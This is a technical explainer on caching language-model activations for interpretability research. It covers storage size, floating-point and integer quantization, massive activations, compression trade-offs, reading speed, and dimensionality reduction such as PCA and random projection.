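# Storing model activations for later analysis: number formats, compression, and the choice of layers and tokens

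## What is an activation cache, and why does it grow so large?

An activation cache is a saved copy of the numbers that a neural network computed internally while processing some text. Interpretability researchers, who study how language models arrive at their outputs, save these numbers so that they can analyse them repeatedly without running the model again. A few gigabytes of text can produce hundreds of terabytes of activations, and one project in 2025 stored about 110 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Researchers therefore look for ways to store less, but nearly all of them discard something that a later analysis might need.

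An activation cache stays on disk for weeks or months, unlike the key-value cache, which a server uses to speed up text generation and normally discards soon afterwards.

### Tokens, layers and sites

A program called a tokenizer prepares text for a language model by splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replacing each token with an integer, its token ID. The model turns each ID into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The length of the list is the model's width, and each position in it is a channel. The worked example below uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its width as 4,096, its depth as 32 layers and its vocabulary as 128,000 tokens.

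Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, so a running sum passes from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Here, an activation means the vector for one token at one point inside the network.

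Attention mixes in the context, so the word "bank" has a different activation in every sentence where it occurs, even at the same layer. This is why a cache grows with the length of the text. If activations depended only on the token, a cache for Llama would need just 128,000 vectors per layer, one for each token in its vocabulary.

Researchers also have to choose where in a layer to read activations. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) uses the word "site" for a combination of model, layer and read-off point. The most common choice is the residual stream after the MLP block. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers three sites per layer in Google's open Gemma 2 models: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after that block.

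### What researchers do with a cache

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the property can be read from the activations at that site, though the model may not use it. Caches for probing tend to be small, because labelled examples are scarce and storing activations for one token per example is often enough.

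Dictionary learning needs no labels. It rests on the hypothesis, for which Lieberum and colleagues cite several lines of evidence, that much of an activation is a sum of a few meaningful directions drawn from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set. It takes an activation $x$, computes a much longer list $f(x)$ in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

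$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros by keeping only the K largest entries in a TopK SAE, or only the entries above a learned threshold in a JumpReLU SAE. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping $f(x)$ sparse. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and a feature is one dictionary entry, meaning a direction together with the tokens on which it is active. Many features are rare, so an SAE must be trained on a lot of text to learn them.

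Activation patching tests whether the activations at a particular site affect a model's output. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Italy is" and replaces the vector at one site and one token with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the saved vector carried information that determines the answer. In steering, the researcher adds a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the activations during a run to change the model's behaviour. Both methods put a vector computed from stored activations back into the model, and any error in that vector passes through all the later layers.

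### The size formula

The size of an uncompressed cache is a product of five factors:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{layers} \times \text{sites per layer} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

If the sites differ in width, each needs its own product, and the total is their sum.

An activation from Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, it takes 8,192 bytes. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on this model with up to 1.28 billion tokens. They report that the full set of activations for one layer takes 9.54 TiB (a TiB is 1,024⁴ bytes, about 10% more than a terabyte). All 32 layers would take about 305 TiB.

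The text behind those 305 TiB takes up only about 5 GB when its 1.28 billion tokens are stored as four-byte IDs. Yeung counts two bytes per token, which is enough for a model such as GPT-2, whose vocabulary of about 50,000 fits into the 65,536 values of a 16-bit integer. Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 does not fit, so software typically uses four bytes. At four bytes per ID, one layer of activations takes up 2,048 times as much space as the text, and 32 layers take up 65,536 times as much.

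The uses described above produce caches of very different sizes. Every row of the table is for Llama-3.1-8B, with two bytes per number and sites that are 4,096 numbers wide.

| Cache | Tokens | Layers × sites | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching: one prompt of 1,024 tokens | 1,024 | 32 × 1 | 256 MiB |
| Probing: 10,000 sentences, last token only | 10,000 | 32 × 1 | 2.4 GiB |
| SAE training, one layer | 1.28 billion | 1 × 1 | 9.54 TiB |
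| SAE training, every layer | 1.28 billion | 32 × 1 | 305 TiB |
| SAE training, every layer, three sites | 1.28 billion | 32 × 3 | 916 TiB |

Someone who patches a handful of prompts can ignore compression, although about 4,000 prompts of that length fill 1 TiB. The extreme sizes come from SAE training. According to Yeung, SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs, stores activations in 32 bits by default, which doubles every figure in the table.

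### How large real caches get

For the original Gemma Scope in 2024, Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 PiB of activations (a PiB is 1,024 TiB), all in 32-bit precision. Eight billion tokens at one site of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB. That model has 42 layers with three sites each, so all 126 sites took roughly 12.3 PiB. Adding Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model with 26 layers, brings the total to the 17 PiB that the team reports for the two models. The rest comes from longer runs of 16 billion tokens for some SAEs, a few layers of the 27B model, and a reserve of spare tokens.

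*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) has since exceeded that total. It covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, again with three SAE sites per layer. It also included transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP block's output from its input. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports approximately 110 petabytes of stored data, about five times the 2024 figure. The project trained over a trillion parameters, but a trillion parameters at four bytes each occupy only 4 terabytes, so nearly all of the 110 petabytes must be something other than finished SAE weights, presumably activations.

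Storing a single layer is more manageable, even for a very large model. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, over 3 billion tokens. The compressed activations took about 33 TB on disk, or 11,000 bytes per token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, lists a width of 7,168, so uncompressed 16-bit activations would take 14,336 bytes per token, or 43 TB in total. Goodfire's files are therefore 77% of the 16-bit size, an average of about 12.3 bits per number. Goodfire does not name its number format or compression method. It is unlikely to have used plain 8-bit storage, which would have needed only 7,168 bytes per token. Lossless compression of 16-bit numbers could produce the reported size, but so could other combinations.

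Goodfire chose 3 billion tokens because it judged that tens of millions are enough for a useful SAE on a smaller model, but that a model of this size needs billions. At 100 tokens per second, collecting the activations would have taken 347 days. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently, to process 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines finish the job in about six hours.

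Goodfire fed the model existing text, including answers the model had generated earlier, so the model could process many tokens of a document in parallel. Generating new text is much slower because the model produces one token at a time. SGLang packs tokens from unrelated documents into one batch and splits long documents into chunks, so the vectors come out of document order. Goodfire's software copies each vector into a spare buffer on the GPU and moves it to main memory in the background. It then sorts the vectors back into sequences, labels each sequence with its document and position, and compresses and writes the result. A researcher could train an SAE on the vectors without those labels, but would need them to look up which words made a feature active.

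### Storing or recomputing

Anyone who has the text and the model's weights can recompute the activations in a cache, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The alternative to a cache is to keep the 5 GB of token IDs, run the model whenever an analysis needs activations, and discard the activations after use. Some SAE training libraries work only this way. They need no disk space for activations, but every new training run has to repeat the model's forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the model over a batch of text).

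Suppose a project uses the same activations $n$ times. Recomputing costs $n$ rounds of forward passes. Storing costs one round, plus the cost of writing the cache, keeping it and reading it $n$ times. Storing pays when

$$(n-1)\,C_{\text{forward}} > C_{\text{write}} + C_{\text{keep}} + n\,C_{\text{read}}$$

With $n = 1$ the left side is zero, and a cache is pure expense.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expected this to hold generally, though the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. They also said that recomputing is better when there is too little disk space, the disks are too slow, or a team knows all its training settings in advance. In that last case, one stream of activations can supply every training run at once, and $n$ falls to 1. The Gemma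 Scope team, by contrast, released more than 2,000 SAEs and wanted the freedom to change the sparsity setting or retrain.

The factor of ten may not hold at other laboratories, so each needs its own calculation. Goodfire's figures allow a rough one. Its harvest took about 480 GPU-hours and produced 33 TB, so each reuse of the cache saves about 14 GPU-hours per terabyte kept. Reusing a smaller model's cache saves less per terabyte, because the computation in a forward pass grows roughly with the number of parameters active for each token, while the size of an activation grows only with the width. Kimi K2 Thinking activates 32 billion parameters per token, four times as many as Llama-3.1-8B. At equal hardware efficiency, reusing the Llama cache would save something like 5 GPU-hours per terabyte, and about half of that for a middle layer, since the forward pass can stop there. For a group that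 rents cloud storage by the month, storing the cache may cost more than a single reuse saves.

A cache of 126 sites saves no more computation than a cache of one site if researchers train on all the sites together, because one forward pass produces the activations of every layer. It saves a great deal if they train on the sites one after another, since each new run would otherwise need its own forward passes.

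The cache must also be read quickly, because an SAE is a shallow network and processes its data fast. Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per batch for an SAE with 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. With their batches of 4,096, that is about 91,000 activations per second. To keep a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B from waiting for data, they needed to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk. They used shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same data after it was read once.

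A cache also does nothing to reduce the work of training the SAE itself, and this limits the gain. Koriagin and colleagues express the limit as an idealised ratio between the computation without a store and the computation with one. If training presents $N$ activations to the SAE, and the store holds $U$ different ones that training reads repeatedly, the ratio is

$$\frac{N\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

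where $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of generating one activation and $C_{\text{SAE}}$ the cost of one training presentation. With 16 passes over the store and generation ten times as expensive as training, the store cuts computation by a factor of 6.8. If the two costs are equal, the factor is only 1.9. The formula leaves out writing, keeping and reading, and Koriagin and colleagues did not measure the running time of a complete pipeline, so these are upper estimates.

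### Where the savings can come from

Projects that do store activations can shrink the cache by reducing any factor in the size formula. They can use fewer bits per number, going from 32 to 16, 8 or 4. They can store fewer numbers per vector, either by projecting the vector onto fewer dimensions or by replacing it with a learned code. They can also record fewer tokens, layers or sites. These reductions multiply, so storing Llama's activations at 4 bits instead of 16, for a quarter of the tokens and every fourth layer, shrinks the cache by a factor of 64, from 305 TiB to less than 5 TiB.

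Rounding and projection alter the cached vectors, and the error may or may not matter for a given analysis. Leaving out tokens or layers creates gaps instead, and a researcher who later needs the missing activations has to run the model again.

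## How are activations stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and what error does each format add?

Storing an activation in fewer bits means rounding each of its numbers to the nearest value that the smaller format can represent. Floating-point formats round each number by up to an amount proportional to its size. Integer formats, which researchers use for the smallest caches, round all the numbers that share a scale by up to the same amount. Integer formats work well when all the channels hold values of similar size, but in many language models a few channels hold values hundreds of times larger than the rest.

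### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent $e$ and a fraction $f$, and its value is

$$\pm\,1.f \times 2^{e}$$

The exponent bits set the range of a format, and the fraction bits set its precision. With $m$ fraction bits, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are $2^{-m}$ apart, so rounding to the nearest one adds an error of at most $2^{-(m+1)}$. The errors and maximum values in this table come from *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (2025).

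| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest relative rounding error | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | $2^{-24}$ (0.000006%) | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | $2^{-11}$ (0.05%) | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | $2^{-8}$ (0.4%) | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| fp8 (the more precise of two common variants) | 4 | 3 | $2^{-4}$ (6%) | 448 |

The bf16 format has the same range as fp32 because both use eight exponent bits, but fp16 is eight times as precise as bf16. Fp16 is therefore the better choice for activations that fit within its range. In fp16, a value that rounds above 65,504 becomes infinity, and a single infinity in a cache makes every average or gradient that includes it unusable.

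Some models have activations above the fp16 maximum. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran 27 open models on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, and recorded the largest values inside each. Gemma 3 27B reached 696,320, more than ten times the fp16 maximum, Gemma 3 4B reached 245,760, and Gemma 2 27B reached 157,696. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 43,008, about two thirds of the maximum, and the Qwen3.5 models stayed below 1,000. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) ran most of its models in fp16 but had to run Gemma 3 in fp32 because its activations were too large for fp16.

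*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that fp16 overflow is very infrequent and that no value in its tests exceeded 1,024. These results may not apply to caching, because the paper studies matrix multiplications, whose inputs have usually just been normalized, while caches mostly hold the residual stream. Chen and colleagues found the largest value in the residual stream in 22 of the 24 models in their main comparison.

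It is safer to measure the largest activation on a sample of text before choosing fp16. If it is too large for fp16, the activations can still be stored in that format after dividing them all by a fixed power of two. Dividing by 16 reduces Gemma 3 27B's peak to 43,520 and loses precision only for values that were smaller than about 0.001 before the division.

### The precision of the forward pass

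Rounding also happens before an activation reaches the disk. A model that runs in bf16 rounds the result of nearly every operation, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

A bf16 forward pass produces bf16 activations, so saving them in bf16 adds no error. Saving them in fp32 doubles the file size and fills half the file with zeros. Saving them in fp16 is normally exact too, provided the values fit, because fp16 has more fraction bits than bf16. Yeung found that an fp16 copy of activations from a bf16 pass of Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, was exact.

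After an fp32 pass, both 16-bit formats lose something. A common measure of the loss is the relative error, which is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the original:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Yeung measured a relative error of 0.02% when storing activations from an fp32 forward pass of GPT-2 small (768 channels) in fp16. bf16 has three fewer fraction bits, so its storage error should be about eight times as large, or 0.16%. When Yeung ran the model in bf16 and stored the activations in fp32, the error was 0.98%. Most of the error in a bf16 cache therefore comes from running the model in bf16 rather than from the storage format.

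The bf16 pass ran 2.21 times as fast as the fp32 pass, which is why many projects accept the error. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) used bf16 for all activations and computations when they trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. They justified this with Gemma Scope's finding that performance was similar with bf16 and fp32 activations. As Yeung notes, that comparison concerned SAEs at inference, and neither team tested whether retraining on the less precise activations yields the same features.

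The 0.98% also may not count as an error. If a developer releases a model in bf16 and users run it in bf16, the bf16 activations produce its real outputs.

### Integer quantization, step by step

An $N$-bit integer can take only $2^N$ values, so the software that writes a cache must map the whole range of an activation onto a small number of levels. Naive quantization does this separately for each token:

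1. Find the largest absolute value in the vector.
2. Divide it by the number of positive levels, which is 127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits. The result is the step size $s$.
3. Divide each number in the vector by $s$, round to the nearest integer and store that integer in $N$ bits.
4. Store $s$ once for the whole vector, as a four-byte fp32 number.
5. To read the vector back, multiply every integer by $s$.

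In symbols:

$$s = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{2^{N-1}-1}, \qquad q_i = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x_i}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{x}_i = s\,q_i$$

For GPT-2 small, this takes 768 + 4 = 772 bytes per token at 8 bits. At 4 bits, each byte holds two integers, so the total is 384 + 4 = 388 bytes. Rounding changes each number by at most half a step, but the step size depends only on the largest channel.

Suppose one of the 768 channels has a value near 100 and the other 767 have values around 1. At 4 bits the step is 100/7, or about 14.3, so the available values are 0, ±14.3, ±28.6 and so on up to ±100. Every value smaller than 7.1 in magnitude rounds to zero, so the file stores zero for every channel except the large one.

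With 8 bits the step is 0.79, so a value of 1 is rounded to 0.79, and anything below 0.39 still rounds to zero. The fp8 format would do better on this vector, since it stores both the 100 and the 1s to within about 6%.

The relative error of the 4-bit version is only 27%, because the large channel accounts for most of the vector's length. The error measured over the whole vector can therefore look tolerable even when a cache has lost nearly all of its channels.

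### Outlier channels and massive activations

An outlier channel, like the one in this example, is large on most tokens, whereas a massive activation is an extreme value that appears on only a few tokens, though usually in the same few channels. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two as distinct but notes that a few massive values can largely determine a shared scale, leaving little resolution for typical values.

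Owen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median, a definition they take from earlier work. Such values typically occur on the first token of a text, on punctuation that separates phrases, and on words with little meaning, such as "of". Their size hardly depends on the text. When the team replaced them with their average, nearly every model predicted text as well as before. But setting them to zero in Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5 to about 9,000 on Wikipedia text. The same change barely harmed the predictions of a few other models, such as Falcon-2-11B.

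A massive activation can be essential to the model yet carry almost no information about the text. A naive integer format still uses most of its levels to cover the range up to that value.

Newer models still have them. In the main comparison by Chen and colleagues, 20 of the 24 models meet the definition. Gemma 3 27B's activations peak at 696,320, in a token whose median magnitude is 31. Naive 4-bit storage of that token would use a step of about 99,000, and 8-bit storage about 5,500, so both would round its typical values to zero.

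The peaks vary widely between models. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than dense models of similar size. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss the peaks jump in early or middle layers and then stay high, while in Gemma and Qwen3.5 they grow gradually with depth. Chen and colleagues also stored activations as 8-bit integers with one scale for the whole tensor (the array that holds many tokens' vectors), and the error tended to be larger in models with higher peaks.

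Massive activations also distort measurements of the damage, so a relative error that is harmless in one model can be serious in another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined the middle layers of ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was about 99.9%. A codec that added a squared error equal to 0.01% of that model's total variance would look almost perfect, but if the error fell outside the dominant direction, it would equal 10% of all the variance outside that direction.

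### Repairing 4-bit storage

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) lists remedies that engineers use to run models at low precision, including giving each token its own scale, keeping some values at higher precision, and transforming the vector so that no channel stands out. The naive quantization described above already uses one scale per token. Yeung tested three further changes on activation caches.

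**Standardizing each channel.** The software estimates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of every channel $j$ on a sample of the cache. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and only then quantizes each token:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Reading the cache reverses these steps. The entire cache shares one mean and one standard deviation per channel, so the size per token stays the same.

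Suppose the large channel in the example varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Standardization gives all the channels the same spread, and if their values follow a bell curve, the largest of 768 will be about 3.4. The step falls from 14.3 to 0.48, so a value of 1 is recovered as roughly 0.96.

**Rotating the vector** with a fixed random rotation matrix replaces each coordinate with a mixture of all the old ones. The vector keeps its length, but the outlier's contribution spreads over every coordinate. In the example, the 100 adds only about 3.6 to a typical coordinate. Reversing the rotation after decoding spreads the rounding error evenly across the channels.

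**Keeping outlier channels in fp16.** The software finds the outlier channels, which have the largest average magnitude on a sample, and stores them separately in fp16. It quantizes the remaining channels with a scale that no longer depends on the outliers. With 16 outlier channels, a GPT-2 token takes 412 bytes instead of 388.

The table applies each method on its own to the example vector at 4 bits.

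| Method | Step size | Typical error in an ordinary channel | Relative error of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 14.3 | 1.0 (the value becomes zero) | 27% |
| Rotation | 1.8 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Standardization | 0.48 of a standard deviation | 0.14 | 4% |
| Large channel in fp16 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 4% |

Rotation does worse here because it only reduces the outlier's effect on the quantization step, rather than removing it. Yeung's rotated codec standardizes before rotating, which leaves little for the rotation to correct.

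A massive activation is harder to standardize because it is absent from most of the tokens that determine the channel's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a channel's value is around 1 on most tokens but 3,000 on one token in a thousand. The channel's standard deviation is then about 95, and the value of 3,000 standardizes to about 32. The quantization step for that token is therefore 4.5 standard deviations, so about 98% of its other channels round to their means. Other tokens avoid this error because each token has its own scale.

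Rotation after standardization would help in this case by spreading the spike over all 768 coordinates, which would reduce the step to about 0.7. Such tokens are rare, so the improvement would hardly affect an average over the whole cache.

A simpler remedy is to leave out the affected tokens. He et al. excluded the tokens that mark the start and end of a text when they trained the Llama Scope SAEs. Delisle and Tan found that dropping the first position in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so other tokens in that model must also have massive values.

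### Sizes and errors measured on GPT-2

Yeung ran GPT-2 small in fp32 on 20 million tokens of web text, saved the residual stream at layer 6, and converted it to the other formats. The last column gives the size after lossless compression with zstd. A dash marks a figure that Yeung does not report.

| Format | Bytes per token | Relative error | Bytes after zstd |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 3,072 | 0 | – |
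| fp16 | 1,536 | 0.02% | 1,419 |
| 8-bit, naive | 772 | 2.7% | 511 |
| 8-bit, standardized and rotated | 772 | 0.55% | 709 |
| 8-bit, 8 channels in fp16 | 780 | 0.93% | – |
| 4-bit, naive | 388 | 45.5% | 146 |
| 4-bit, standardized | 388 | 10.3% | 304 |
| 4-bit, standardized and rotated | 388 | 10.0% | 308 |
| 4-bit, 16 channels in fp16 | 412 | – | 309 |

Standardization reduces the error of 4-bit storage by more than a factor of four and adds no bytes per token. The rotation lowers the error only from 10.3% to 10.0%, and Yeung recommends leaving it out at 4 bits. Standardizing and rotating together reduce the 8-bit error by a factor of nearly five, but Yeung did not test standardization alone at 8 bits.

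The standardized 4-bit cache is 7.9 times smaller than the fp32 cache and 4.0 times smaller than a 16-bit cache. The 16-bit comparison is more relevant for most current models, because they run in bf16 and their activations can be stored in 16 bits without loss. The 4-bit cache's relative error is about ten times that of a bf16 forward pass.

Yeung did not test fp8 or block-scaled formats (which give each small group of channels its own scale). Fp8 has seven fewer fraction bits than fp16, so its error should be 128 times as large, or about 2.6%, if all values fit within its maximum of 448. This estimate is about the same as the error of naive 8-bit integers and nearly five times that of standardized and rotated 8-bit integers.

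### Why the worst codec compresses best

After quantization, lossless entropy coding can shrink the file further by giving frequent values short codes and rare ones long codes. It saves more when some values are much more common than others. The method is named for the entropy of the distribution, which sets the lower limit on the average code length.

The compressor shrinks fp16 by a factor of only 1.08 because the fraction bits look almost random, though the exponents follow a pattern. It shrinks standardized 4-bit storage by a factor of 1.28, to 304 bytes per token, or about 3.2 bits per number. Normally distributed values rounded to steps of 0.48 standard deviations have an entropy of about 3.1 bits each, so a better compressor could save little more unless it exploited relationships between channels.

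Naive 4-bit storage compresses by a factor of 2.65, to 1.5 bits per number, because most of its integers are zero and long runs of zeros take very few bits to encode. The quantizer has already destroyed the information that would have taken up more space, and SAEs trained on this cache lose more features than they would from a change of random seed.

A large lossless saving on quantized data is therefore a warning sign, and ranking formats by final file size favours the ones that waste the most levels. Lossless compression shrinks naive 8-bit data by a factor of 1.51, compared with 1.09 for the standardized and rotated version, but the naive version's error is nearly five times as large.

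### CLT-Forge: compression inside a training library

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a library with compressed caching for training cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of several later layers. Training requires the activations of every layer at once, so the cache grows quickly.

The library quantizes activations to 8-bit integers with one scale per layer. It divides the data into fixed-size chunks, stores the scales with each chunk, and can compress each chunk separately with zstd or LZ4. A training run can then load and decode one chunk without reading the others. LZ4 reads and writes faster, while zstd produces smaller files. Draye and colleagues find zstd attractive in practice because a researcher writes a cache once and reads it many times.

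With zstd, the 8-bit files were up to 3.6 times smaller than the uncompressed files, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. The uncompressed files must have been 16-bit, because 8-bit integers alone would be four times smaller than fp32. The integers therefore halve the size, and zstd shrinks it by up to a further factor of 1.8. Lossless compression saved more here than Yeung saw with naive 8-bit storage, but the error was also larger.

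The likely cause is that all the tokens of a layer share one scale, so a single massive activation can set the step size for every token. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and sites, and possibly different definitions of the error. Still, standardizing the channels before quantization would be an easy improvement to try.

Draye and colleagues report that compression reduced the cache for a 300-million-token run on Llama-3.2-1B from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. That is a factor of five, which exceeds the stated maximum of 3.6. The size formula gives 19.7 TB for 16 layers with one 16-bit vector of 2,048 channels per token at each layer, but a transcoder needs both the input and the output of each MLP block. The terabyte figures are therefore best read as approximate. The transcoder trained in this run explained about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs,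 but the paper does not compare it with one trained on uncompressed activations, so the effect of the 12.5% error is unknown.

The same paper compares the speed of computing activations during training, writing a cache, and reading an existing one. Reading was the fastest. Several machines can write different parts of a cache in parallel, so fewer reuses are needed to make up for the time spent writing it.

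### Reading speed

A smaller cache may not make training faster. A 4-bit file has fewer bytes to read than an fp32 file but takes more work to decode, because the software has to unpack two integers from each byte, multiply them by the token's scale and undo the standardization.

Yeung timed complete SAE training runs for GPT-2 small on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The table gives the speed in tokens per second with the cache on a local disk, averaged over two runs.

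| Format | CPU decodes | GPU decodes |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 117,000 | 118,500 |
| fp16 | 114,600 | 121,000 |
| 4-bit, standardized | 92,900 | 129,100 |

The best 4-bit run was 1.09 times as fast as the best fp32 run, below the 1.10 that Yeung had set before the experiment as the smallest material gain. With the cache on a network drive, the ratio was 1.04. The 4-bit cache was slower than fp32 when the CPU decoded it. Moving decoding to the GPU increased the 4-bit cache's speed by 39%, a much larger effect than the choice of format.

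Compression helps more when storage is slow. At the speeds in the table, an fp32 cache must deliver about 367 MB per second and a 4-bit cache about 48. The network drive supplied between 60 and 840 MB per second, depending on the run, and one fp32 run that had to wait for data reached 41% of the best fp32 speed. The 4-bit cache was small enough, at 7.8 GB, that it may have stayed in the machine's memory after copying, which would make its local result look better than it should.

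On a laptop, the storage format made no practical difference to training speed. Training used about 10,000 tokens per second, and even the slowest loader, which read 4-bit activations with 16 channels kept in fp16, supplied 55,000.

GPT-2 small has only 768 channels, so these timings are weak evidence about larger models. For Gemma 2 9B, the Gemma Scope team read activations at more than 1 GiB per second. A 4-bit cache would cut that rate to about an eighth, which could help a lot when many training jobs share the same disks.

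### Library defaults and common practice

SAELens defaults to fp32, as Yeung found in the library's configuration file on 9 August 2026. For a model that runs in bf16, this default doubles the size of the cache without adding information. Yeung has also released an adapter that lets the SAELens trainer read directly from a compressed cache.

Delisle and Tan ran most of their models in fp16 but used bf16 for Gemma, which avoids the overflow described above. According to Draye and colleagues, EleutherAI maintains a version of its Sparsify library for cross-layer transcoders that computes activations during training, so it needs no storage format.

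## Can activations be stored with fewer dimensions or as learned codes?

A researcher can store fewer numbers per activation instead of storing every channel in fewer bits. Principal component analysis (PCA) and random projection replace the vector with a shorter one, while a learned code replaces it with a short list of dictionary entries. These methods can make the files very small, but they discard some parts of the activation entirely, whereas careful rounding keeps an approximate value for every channel.

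### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most. As a storage format it works like this:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix of the activations on a sample of the cache.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of that matrix with the largest eigenvalues, and make them the columns of a matrix $V_k$. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its eigenvector.
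3. For each token, store the $k$ coordinates $z = V_k^\top (x - \mu)$.
4. To read the vector back, compute $\hat{x} = \mu + V_k z$.

The whole cache shares $\mu$ and $V_k$. Yeung tested PCA on GPT-2 small with $k = 256$, a third of the model's 768 channels. In fp16, $V_k$ takes about 0.4 MB and each token takes 512 bytes.

PCA has the smallest average squared error of any linear projection onto $k$ dimensions. That makes it the best such projection if all errors matter equally, but a later analysis may depend on a direction with little variance. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 5 to one token in a thousand. It contributes only about $0.001 \times 25 = 0.025$ to the variance along its direction. A direction along which activations vary across tokens with a standard deviation of 1 has 40 times as much variance, so PCA would keep that direction first and might drop the feature.

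Massive activations make variance an even worse guide for choosing $k$. A common rule is to keep enough components to explain 99% of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction holds about 99.9% of the variance, so following this rule would mean storing one number per token. Standardizing the channels first helps with outlier channels, but rare features still contribute little variance.

Yeung's PCA cache had a smaller relative error than naive 4-bit storage, but SAEs retrained on it recovered fewer of the original features. The PCA cache was also larger than the standardized 4-bit cache. Storing the PCA coordinates as 8-bit integers would reduce them to 260 bytes, but the other 512 dimensions would still be missing.

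Averaging activations over many tokens does not recover the directions that PCA removes, because PCA removes the same directions from every token. Rounding errors differ from token to token, so averaging partly cancels them.

### Random projection

A random projection does not depend on the data. The software draws a $k \times d$ matrix $R$ of random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/k$, where $d$ is the width of the activation and $k$ is the number of values to keep, and stores $Rx$ for each token. Distances between the shorter vectors approximate distances between the original ones. With normally distributed entries, the typical relative error in a squared distance is $\sqrt{2/k}$, or about 9% for $k = 256$. That is often accurate enough for clustering activations or finding similar ones.

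The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a guarantee for every pair of vectors at once. In a common form, it guarantees that some linear projection of $n$ vectors to $k$ dimensions changes no squared distance by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

For a million vectors, $4 \ln n$ is 55.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the denominator is 0.00467, so the bound is about 11,800 dimensions. GPT-2 small's activations have 768, so the lemma does not guarantee this level of distortion if they are projected to fewer dimensions. The table lists the number of dimensions required for a million vectors at other levels of distortion.

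| Allowed change in squared distance | Dimensions required |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11,842 |
| 20% | 3,189 |
| 30% | 1,536 |
| 50% | 664 |

The number of dimensions the lemma requires does not depend on the original width, so the lemma is most useful for data with hundreds of thousands of coordinates. That number is high because the guarantee covers all 500 billion pairs, for any set of vectors. A much smaller projection may still work on a particular cache, but only a test on that cache can show this.

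Even if a random projection preserves distances, a decoder without further knowledge of the data can recover only the part of $x$ that lies in the random $k$-dimensional subspace. On average, this part has $k/d$ of the squared length. Keeping 256 of 768 dimensions loses two thirds of the squared length, which is a relative error of about 82%. Random projection suits analyses that work directly on the short vectors, but it is a poor choice for those that need the original activations, such as SAE training.

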